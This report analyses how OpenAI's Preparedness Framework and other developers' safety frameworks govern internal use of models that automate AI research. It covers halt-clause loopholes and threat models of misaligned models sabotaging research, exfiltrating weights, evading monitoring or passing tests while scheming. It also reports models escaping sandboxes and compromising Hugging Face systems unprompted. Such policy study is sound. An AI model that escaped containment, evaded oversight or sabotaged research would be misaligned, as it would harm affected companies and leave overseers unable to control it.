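# How the Safety Frameworks of OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Other AI Developers Treat Internal Use of Their Models

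## What a safety framework can stop: training, internal use or release

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on what it will do if one of its models becomes capable of causing severe harm. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and a company first piloted such a policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), last updated in December 2025, compares the published policies of twelve developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The survey below leaves out Anthropic and Google DeepMind and focuses on whether the other companies promise to limit what their own staff do with a dangerous model, or only what they offer to the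 public.

Most of the promises are conditional. A company describes a capability threshold, such as a model being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. It then runs evaluations, which are tests meant to draw out the most a model can do, to see whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the company must respond with safeguards against misuse, security controls against theft, or a halt until those are in place. Someone then decides whether the response is good enough. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person the chief executive names makes that decision. They hear from an internal safety group first but may accept whatever risk remains.

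A company's commitment to halt applies only to abilities for which it has set a threshold. Without a threshold for automated AI research, for example, a model's ability to do that research would never trigger a halt. Leaving aside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, METR counts only OpenAI, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon as including automated AI research among the risks they cover.

### Development, internal use and release

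A halt clause also has to specify which activity must stop, whether development, internal use or release. Development means training, fine-tuning and testing a model before anyone uses it for ordinary work. Internal use begins when employees, or automated agents running inside the company, use the model for ordinary work, including AI research. Release gives outsiders access through an app, a paid programming interface or a download of the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

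Many frameworks use the word "deployment" for some or all of these stages, and the word is ambiguous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) reviewed more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. If a company promises not to "deploy" a dangerous model but never defines the term, it can read the promise as covering only release or as covering internal use too.

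Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues, and Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, limit it to systems available only to the developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models that customers can pay to use but that the developer also uses for its most sensitive work. They define internal deployment by task, counting any model that does AI research, generates training data, evaluates other models or maintains the developer's core infrastructure. This definition is more useful for frameworks because a model that automates research does so whether or not it is also on sale. "Internal use" here therefore covers both released and unreleased models.

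The version of a model that staff use can differ a good deal from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with any request, which companies use for research because refusals get in the way. Internal systems may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. Refusal training and content filters are the usual safeguards at release, so a framework that requires safeguards only for release may leave the internal version without them.

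Stopping each of the three activities also has a different effect. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains in a footnote that taking a model off a public interface ends misuse by customers, and stopping internal use ends the risks of that use, but stopping training leaves the trained weights on the company's servers, where they can still be stolen. This is a good reason to require security controls during development, and eleven of the twelve frameworks provide for securing the weights.

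METR found conditions for stopping deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for stopping development in eight. Without Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the figures are seven and six out of ten. METR found only deployment conditions for Amazon, Naver and xAI, only development conditions for Magic and NVIDIA, and neither for Cohere. None of the nine elements that METR compares is a condition for halting internal use. METR's rationale for deployment halts, that broad user access could enable catastrophic misuse, is about release.

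It is not difficult to draft a framework that treats internal use separately. In a sample framework of November 2025, METR (2025) set out a single procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with "development, release, or use". Participants in an Oxford study, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes. For example, one might trigger closer scrutiny of a system and another a pause in its development.

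### Why automated research is a special case

It makes sense to control many of the dangers in these frameworks at the point of release. A model that can help people make a pathogen does most of its damage once the public can use it. METR acknowledges that testing before release suits products whose risks come from malicious users or mass adoption, much as crash tests suit cars. Employees are also easier to vet and supervise than anonymous customers, although an employee could still misuse a model.

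AI self-improvement capability, a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research, does not fit that pattern. The most obvious user of an automated researcher is the company that built it. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have. Automating their work helps the leading company extend its lead, and a company might hold back release to keep that advantage. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment, because a company's private use of its models determines which models exist later, and when. A barrier at the point of release takes effect only after all this has happened, and it never takes effect if the company doesn't release the model.

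METR warned that a model with unintended goals might sabotage further research or copy its own weights out of the company. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code or poison the training data of its successors. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, raised the concern that even a well-behaved model might speed up progress so much that defences against new capabilities arrive too late. It also warned that the gap between the models a company uses and those the public can use might widen.

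OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases, an example cited by Charnock and colleagues. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter based partly on the premise that their employers were close to fully automating AI research. IFP examined the letter and judged that this premise was uncertain but had empirical support. It found the case for serious risk harder to measure and more dependent on qualitative argument, but concluded that policymakers could not rule out the risk. That assessment seems fair, and it is reason enough to care whether a halt clause covers training, internal use or release.

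### Model M

Suppose a developer finishes training a model, M, that can do most of the work of the developer's researchers. Evaluations show that M has crossed the developer's threshold for AI self-improvement, and the safeguards the framework requires do not exist yet. The developer wants to start work on a successor, N. The table treats each kind of halt clause separately, though real frameworks often combine them.

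| The clause halts | Releasing M | Training M further | Staff using M for research | Using M to build N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release only | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| M's further development | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if N counts as a separate model |
| Internal use | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If a clause restricts only release, a developer that withholds model M loses the revenue from it but can continue all its research. It can run many copies of M to design experiments, write training code and generate data for a successor, N. Once N is finished, the same clause applies, so the developer keeps N off the market too and uses it to build the next model. The developer has complied with the clause throughout, and outsiders can see only that it hasn't launched anything for a while.

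A halt on M's further development may stop little, because M is already finished. It would be stricter if M were halfway through training. Its effect then depends mainly on whether N counts as a new model or as further development of M. If the developer starts N from M's weights, it can hardly deny that it is developing M further. If it trains N from scratch, with M writing the code, it has a decent argument that the clause does not apply. A broader clause that barred the developer from training any model as capable as M would block N's training run. The developer could still use M during the halt to improve methods and run small experiments, then apply the results once the halt ended.

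Only the clause on internal use stops staff from using M to build N. They could still build N by hand or with older models, presumably more slowly, unless a development halt also applied. A company might instead allow internal use under conditions, such as monitoring M's actions, restricting who has access or having people review its code. Once the company met those conditions, staff could use M to build N, and the protection would depend on how effective the conditions were.

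Exemptions for research are another weak point. The developer has to run M to test it, and may well want to use M to help create the missing safeguards. But building N is also research, so a loosely worded exemption would leave the clause with no effect. Kwon and Casper found a similar problem in regulation, where the line between exempt research and operational internal use is often unclear.

If the developer evaluates M only in the weeks before launch, its staff may already have been using M for months, with no test results that could trigger a clause on internal use. METR therefore recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities, at a minimum, before widespread internal use.

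### The promise made in Seoul

Most of the companies in the survey had no framework of their own before 2025. The earliest promise they can be measured against is a set of voluntary commitments by sixteen companies, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signers: nine American companies (OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Google, Anthropic, IBM and Inflection AI), Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

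In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies commit to setting thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it (paragraph 2). They also promise to develop and deploy models further only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds (paragraph 4). "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds.

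For M, this is a strong promise on paper. If M's risks exceeded the limit and the developer could not reduce them enough, it could neither release M nor train it further. The promise would also cover N if the developer expected N's risks to exceed the limit, because the wording applies to any model, whether people or automated systems build it.

Whether staff could go on using M for other work is less certain. The signers did not define "deploy". The words "at all" and a separate commitment to assess risks across the whole AI lifecycle suggest that it includes internal use. But where the signers mention unreleased models, they are concerned with protecting the weights. California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice, both written later, explicitly mention use.

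The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul text as a commitment by companies to halt models that pose extreme risks until they can make them safe, but said regulation would have to accompany it. That qualification matters because the companies themselves set the thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and decide whether they have crossed them. They can also change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

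### Who had a framework, and when

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework well before the Seoul deadline, on 18 December 2023, the same day as Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). This first version already set one limit for deploying a model and a higher one for developing it further.

Magic, a Californian start-up that builds coding models, had published its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness Policy by early July 2024, when Clark (2024) covered it in *Import AI 378*. Magic had not yet joined the Seoul commitments. It later joined alongside NVIDIA and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, whose addition MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025.

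Naver, the South Korean internet company, probably published its framework in 2024 as well. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, appears to list frameworks in order of publication and places Naver's after Magic's and before Meta's. In August 2024, however, METR counted only three detailed public frameworks, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so it evidently did not put Magic's or Naver's in the same class at that point.

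The remaining seven developers, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, first published their frameworks in 2025, most of them around the Paris summit that February. METR's March edition of *Common Elements* includes all seven. Six of them signed the Seoul text in May 2024, so their frameworks can be compared with it to see whether they kept, narrowed or dropped the promise not to develop or deploy. NVIDIA made the same promise only in February 2025.

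## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, a beta in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet new rules in California and the European Union. The beta set a lower threshold than version 2 for halting work on a model that automates AI research. Neither version clearly prohibits staff from using such a model.

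### The December 2023 beta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) scored models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each model received one score before safeguards, which OpenAI called "mitigations", and another after them. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the second score was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

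OpenAI could therefore keep training a model that scored "high" but could not deploy it. A footnote defines deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact". This definition excludes internal use, which removes the ambiguity that Stix and colleagues found in most legal texts but means that staff could use a "high" model without OpenAI having deployed it. The same footnote defines development as the range of activities that enhance the technology. Using one model to build the next would fit that definition, but the rule only governed further development of the scored model itself.

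The closest OpenAI came to limiting staff access was a security measure. The company promised to strengthen its security against theft if a model reached "high" before mitigations, or if OpenAI forecast that it would. It wrote that this "might require" restricting access to a short list of named people, which would have excluded most employees.

Self-improvement came under model autonomy. A model scored "high" if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in OpenAI's production code that amounted to a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a code change that trains a new model to be better at editing code. A model scored "critical" if it could survive and replicate outside OpenAI with minimal instruction, copy itself past the company's current security, or conduct AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI's example of the last was a model that finds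 and confirms, without help, a way to double the efficiency of its computing. OpenAI warned that such a model could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle in which each improvement makes the next easier.

OpenAI committed that by the time a model reached "critical", it would have enough mitigations in place to bring the model's score back down to "high". It exempted development that makes a model safer. In a worked example, staff forecast that a model in training will become "critical" in cybersecurity within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until the mitigations are in place.

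OpenAI also planned to run its evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power used to train a model more than doubled. OpenAI could have identified a dangerous model this way well before anyone planned a launch.

### High and Critical self-improvement in version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 dropped the two lower levels and split up the autonomy category. AI self-improvement became one of three "Tracked Categories", alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds.

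A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for each of them would, compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two signs is enough:

- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
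- The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

Version 2 raised the threshold for Critical. Under the beta, a model qualified if it could do AI research entirely on its own, even if it did the research no better than a competent human. Under version 2, it must be superhuman or have produced a fivefold acceleration. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary in his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2025) called the older conditions "five alarm fires" in their own right. He also questioned the 2024 baseline for High, and thought the models of April 2025 would already have been very close to High if measured against 2021.

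For a model that reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls that meet its High standard, including strict access limits, multi-factor authentication, logging and penetration tests. These controls make the model harder to steal or tamper with, but they don't limit its use, so an employee with legitimate access can still use it to do AI research. OpenAI describes High as a milestone at which self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and by which the company must have made significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical will require.

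Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys any High model. For self-improvement, it lists no safeguards beyond security. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI would be content to sell public access to a model rated High for self-improvement. He added that a company with anything close to a superhuman researcher would keep it from competitors anyway, for ordinary business reasons.

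OpenAI may be well past High already. In September, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's statement that its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If a day of that work is worth a day from a good mid-career engineer, each researcher has the equivalent of three such assistants. The same month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed among the company's main goals "building an automated AI researcher", which is very close to the capability at which OpenAI has promised to halt.

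### How much progress fits inside "several months"

The lagging indicator is met only after progress has continued at five times the 2024 pace for several months, and OpenAI does not define "several". The model would count as Critical only after 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace if "several" means three, or 30 months' worth if it means six.

| Speed compared with 2024 | Months of 2024-pace progress after three months | After six months |
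|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 6 | 12 |
| Five times as fast | 15 | 30 |
| Rising steadily from five to ten times | 22.5 | 45 |

The bottom row is there because an acceleration that reaches five times has no obvious reason to stay there.

The same calculation can be done in model generations. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. At that faster pace, three months would produce about three generations and six months would produce six or seven. Mowshowitz also arrived at three, then raised his estimate to at least four because each new model would help to build the next. His example, in which GPT-6 has led to GPT-9 or GPT-10 by the time OpenAI notices, overstates the progress. Whole-number GPT models since GPT-2 have come more than a year apart, so 15 months of progress would not cover three of them.

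OpenAI also attributes the acceleration to "the model", but if M produces a better successor in four weeks, researchers will presumably switch to the successor, and by the third month M will no longer be causing any acceleration. Read literally, no single model might ever meet the indicator. Counting the whole line of models together is more sensible, but even then the indicator can only be met after staff have used AI for research for months, so it cannot help anyone decide whether that use should begin.

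In OpenAI's defence, the lagging indicator is an alternative to the leading one, and Mowshowitz had heard that it was meant as a backstop. OpenAI also says that models it forecasts to reach Critical need additional safeguards during development, so it is not supposed to wait for the lagging indicator. It must then rely on the leading indicator, for which it names no test.

### The LessWrong critique and its two-month limit

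A May 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often publish, criticizes both indicators. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the leading indicator is useless for early warning because a model that meets it already outperforms the best human researchers. For the lagging indicator, the post assumes six months at a constant fivefold speed and estimates roughly three years of progress. The exact product is two and a half years, but the period of acceleration beforehand could account for the difference. Two months of steady increase from normal speed to fivefold would add another six months of progress. The post notes for comparison that Anthropic used a twofold threshold.

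Second, the post argues that nobody can measure the acceleration, because OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor a way to compare one release with another. It cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, of how fast pretraining becomes more efficient, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The upper bound is only about three times the lower, so the estimate does not quite support the post's suggestion that a fivefold acceleration might be indistinguishable from noise. The objection is stronger for short periods and for gains from later stages of training, which are harder to measure.

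OpenAI provided stronger evidence for this complaint six months later, when it published a record of how well its base models predict text. METR (November 2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from it that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This apparent acceleration is greater than the fivefold one in the lagging indicator and has lasted most of a year, longer than the several months required, but Version 2 gives no way to tell whether OpenAI has met the indicator. Lower prediction error is not obviously a "generational improvement", METR's baseline is not 2024, and the acceleration may have causes other than the models' own research. The threshold therefore needs a better definition.

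A third complaint, made in the post, is that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the report it published with that model, lists outside evaluators for biological and cyber capabilities but none for self-improvement. In version 2 OpenAI commits to third-party evaluation only when it decides that a deployment warrants it.

As a replacement, the post proposes a halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, exceeds two months. An independent body would decide whether a model had crossed that threshold. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Two months is the post's estimate of how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to produce a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. The post describes the number as somewhat arbitrary.

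An important advantage of this trigger is that a company can measure a time horizon before it lets staff use the model, while the lagging indicator depends on the results of that use. The limit is also a number, so outsiders could see whether a model had crossed it. But the measurement would require a set of tasks that take people two months each, with reliable human times for them, and METR's estimates are already noisy for much shorter tasks. A time horizon is also a poor guide to the pace of research, because a company might get a large acceleration from thousands of copies of a model that can only do week-long tasks.

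The post's timetable also looks too long. It puts the limit about two years away if horizons double every three and a half months. But METR measured a horizon of about 14 hours for a leading model in early 2026, and two months of work is about 330 hours. That is fewer than five doublings away, or around 16 months. The two-year estimate is right only if the two months include nights and weekends.

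The proposal also leaves the report's main question unresolved, because it uses the word "halt" without specifying whether staff must stop using the model. A company could therefore adopt the two-month limit, stop training the model and let the model continue doing research.

### When safeguards are "specified"

OpenAI's response to Critical self-improvement is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On this wording, the halt could end before the safeguards exist. For example, OpenAI could specify that a monitoring system must catch 99% of attempts at sabotage, and then resume development before it had built a system that good. The parallel clause for cybersecurity supports this reading, since it commits OpenAI to specifying "standards".

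In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI promised mitigations "in place", and it has since used that stronger idea again. According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company called for common thresholds at which developers would have to show that adequate safeguards are in place before continuing.

Version 2 is stronger outside its table of thresholds. It requires systems at Critical to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risks during development, whatever OpenAI's plans for release. The most reasonable reading combines this requirement with the one in the table, so that OpenAI halts development until it knows which safeguards would be sufficient, then continues only with sufficient safeguards operating. But OpenAI does not explicitly commit to halting if the second condition is not met,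 so the protection depends on what its leadership accepts as sufficient.

Section 4.4 is headed "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development". In it, OpenAI says that models which have reached Critical, or which it forecasts will reach it, need extra safety and security controls during development. Its approach must withstand misaligned models and malicious people, including insiders. The heading suggests that OpenAI intended employees to wait for the safeguards before using a Critical model, but the text below it doesn't say so and never mentions internal use.

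OpenAI also does not say exactly what it would stop developing. The restriction in the beta applied to "that model", but in version 2 OpenAI refers only to "further development". This could mean development of the Critical model, which would leave OpenAI free to train a successor from scratch, or development of any more capable model, which would delay the successor too. OpenAI's references to "the covered system" support the narrower reading. Its stated reason for the threshold, that AI research might move too fast for its oversight to keep up, supports the broader one. Pausing development of one model would not address that risk if the model were still helping to build another.

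OpenAI deliberately left its response to Critical models unfinished. It had no such models in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one. Stein-Perlman (2025) noted at the time that OpenAI had not yet worked out this response, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published on AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks companies' safety practices.

### Agents that never leave the company

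Version 2 does cover some unreleased systems. OpenAI applies it to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. One of its examples is agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence, "including significant agents deployed only internally". Deployment therefore includes some internal use, whereas in the beta it meant only release.

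To qualify, an agent must represent a substantial increase in the capability frontier. That covers model M when staff first use it for work, but perhaps not a modest upgrade a month later, even if a series of such upgrades adds up to a large increase. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Testing has also moved closer to deployment. OpenAI now promises evaluations before each covered deployment, and tests a model during development only if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model after failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

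Once the framework covers an internal agent, the requirements depend on the capability category. OpenAI explicitly requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" only for High cybersecurity capability. It reasons that a model that is skilled at hacking and can act on its own for long periods might break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, or disable the systems that monitor it. OpenAI could then lose the ability to track every other risk. For High self-improvement, OpenAI describes the danger in terms of pace and requires only security measures.

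The argument about hacking is sound, but it does not explain the omission. An automated researcher does not need to break into the training code if staff have allowed it to edit that code. It could leave a flaw in a successor model or skew a safety experiment through its ordinary work. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI says several categories pose misalignment risks but requires misalignment safeguards in only one. Stein-Perlman wanted High capability in self-improvement to trigger them too.

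OpenAI could also require a report on safeguards against misalignment under long-range autonomy, one of its Research Categories. It lists this as a "potential response" for models with High capabilities in any Tracked Category. A self-improving model that can work alone for long periods could qualify. Stein-Perlman found it unclear whether OpenAI would measure this kind of autonomy or act on the result.

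In practice the cybersecurity requirement will probably catch many automated researchers, because a model that is very good at writing and debugging code tends to be good at finding holes in it. The standard is loose, however. OpenAI can satisfy it by establishing one or more of five claims for each plausible route to severe harm:

- The model cannot carry out the necessary tasks autonomously.
- It reliably acts on human values.
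- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- Human and automated oversight would catch and stop it.
- The system it runs in denies it the necessary access.

Evidence for the second claim could include tests by adversarial staff and the record of earlier models. Stein-Perlman objected that a scheming model could behave well in tests and take a catastrophic action only rarely, after deployment. This objection applies less to the last two claims because they do not depend on the model's good intentions. Stein-Perlman still considered version 2 much better on this point than the beta, which had a single sentence on misalignment.

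### Rival developers and final decisions

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause also lets it lower the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's and share information to support that claim.

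The LessWrong post calls this clause an escape hatch. Stein-Perlman approved of it, although he did not trust OpenAI to stay ahead of its rival on safety. He thought it was better for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards and admit it publicly than to do so silently, and that the clause might make such an admission easier.

The logic holds up reasonably well for biological weapons. If novices can already learn how to make a pathogen from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm. The logic is much weaker for self-improvement, where the danger comes from what OpenAI does with its own model. A rival's reckless automated research does not make OpenAI's safer, and two companies moving fast with weak oversight are presumably worse than one. OpenAI should therefore find it hard to meet its own condition about overall risk. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition,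 and the clause applies to Critical models as well as High ones. A lower Critical standard would be quicker to specify, which would shorten the halt.

As in the beta, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate has the final say. That person also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Proposed changes to the framework follow the same process, so the person who would have to order a halt can also approve new wording for the halt clause, unless the board objects. Stein-Perlman expected neither the advisory group nor the board to prevail against leadership, and version 2 gives the advisory group no power to overrule it.

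The beta gave a Preparedness team the job of running evaluations and sending monthly reports to the board. The decision-making rules in version 2 do not mention the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. It continues to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers much smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

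Self-improvement has no category of its own here. OpenAI treats it as one source of "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. There are three tiers:

| Tier | Ability to do work | Ability to escape oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
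| 2 | Broadly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the top experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

These tiers combine competence at work with the ability to avoid detection, which version 2 handles separately. That is an improvement for internal use, since the most worrying automated researcher is one whose sabotage nobody would notice. But OpenAI does not explain which tier applies to a model that matches an expert at research but is poor at avoiding detection. Its research ability would put it in Tier 2, while its poor ability to avoid detection would put it in Tier 1. OpenAI also calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and assigns no particular response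 to any of them.

Its decision rule is the same for all tiers. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model "for continued development and internal use (where applicable)", and may deploy it. This is the clearest sign in any of OpenAI's frameworks that internal use needs approval. If the risk is too high, the rule explicitly prohibits only deployment: the model "is not deployed" without further mitigations. OpenAI does not say that it would also withhold approval for internal use, though a reader can infer this.

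OpenAI also limits these processes to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal ones, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. An internal model that speeds up research fivefold without circumventing oversight would seem to fall outside them.

### No version 3 by early December 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework, and that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite. OpenAI appears not to have published a version 3 by early December.

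OpenAI has continued to use version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so.

The closest substitute is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November. It divides OpenAI's safeguards among three stages: sandboxes during research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment; and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment. The post therefore treats internal use separately, which version 2 does only in the heading of section 4.4. But it describes current safeguards and does not change the High and Critical definitions of self-improvement, or the response to either.

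### Model M under OpenAI's rules

Model M, the hypothetical system that can do most of the work of its developer's researchers, would clearly reach High in version 2. It would reach Critical only if it were superhuman or had already produced the fivefold acceleration. The table shows the consequences of the self-improvement rules alone. The beta scores are post-mitigation.

| Rules and M's level | Releasing M | Training M further | Staff using M for research | Using M to build N |
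|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, "high" | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Beta, "critical" | Forbidden | Forbidden, except to make M safer | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Version 2, High | Allowed with security controls | Allowed with security controls | Allowed with security controls | Allowed with security controls |
| Version 2, Critical, safeguards not yet specified | Forbidden | Forbidden | No explicit rule | Forbidden only if "further development" includes N |

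If M reaches High, OpenAI has more freedom to release it than under the beta, and the same freedom to use it internally. Suppose OpenAI doesn't release M but has its researchers use it to build N. The leading indicator is not met, because M is not superhuman. If M and its successors make progress five times as fast as it was in 2024, OpenAI can continue for several months before the lagging indicator is met. By then it may have finished N and two more generations.

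If M also reached High in cybersecurity, OpenAI would need safeguards against misalignment before using it on a large scale. Once OpenAI judged those safeguards sufficient, M could go on building N.

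## What OpenAI did when a model reached the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for Critical models in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached that level. The concern was Astra's ability to hack, not its ability to do AI research. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, continued the rest under tighter security and released the model that autumn. It paused training more broadly in July and September, after models had broken out of isolated environments, and neither pause depended on a capability rating.

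### The Hugging Face incident

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced to reveal the full risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's disclosures, describes the main model involved as an internal research model, about as large as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not plan to release.

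A rule that applied only at release would not have covered this model. A rule on internal use might have missed it too, since OpenAI was testing the model and staff were not using it for ordinary work. OpenAI was also not monitoring the model that escaped. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

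OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dated this first halt to July.

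OpenAI had by then also stopped its own staff from using a model. In a post of 20 July, it described a system designed to work alone for very long periods, which behaved in unwanted ways during a limited internal trial. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. No capability threshold triggered the pause, which worked because OpenAI had started with a small trial that people were watching.

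### The August finding on Astra

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its evaluations and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. A model is Critical in this category if it can, without human guidance, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

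OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the immediate measures. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company planned to "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, whereas the framework uses the word "halt".

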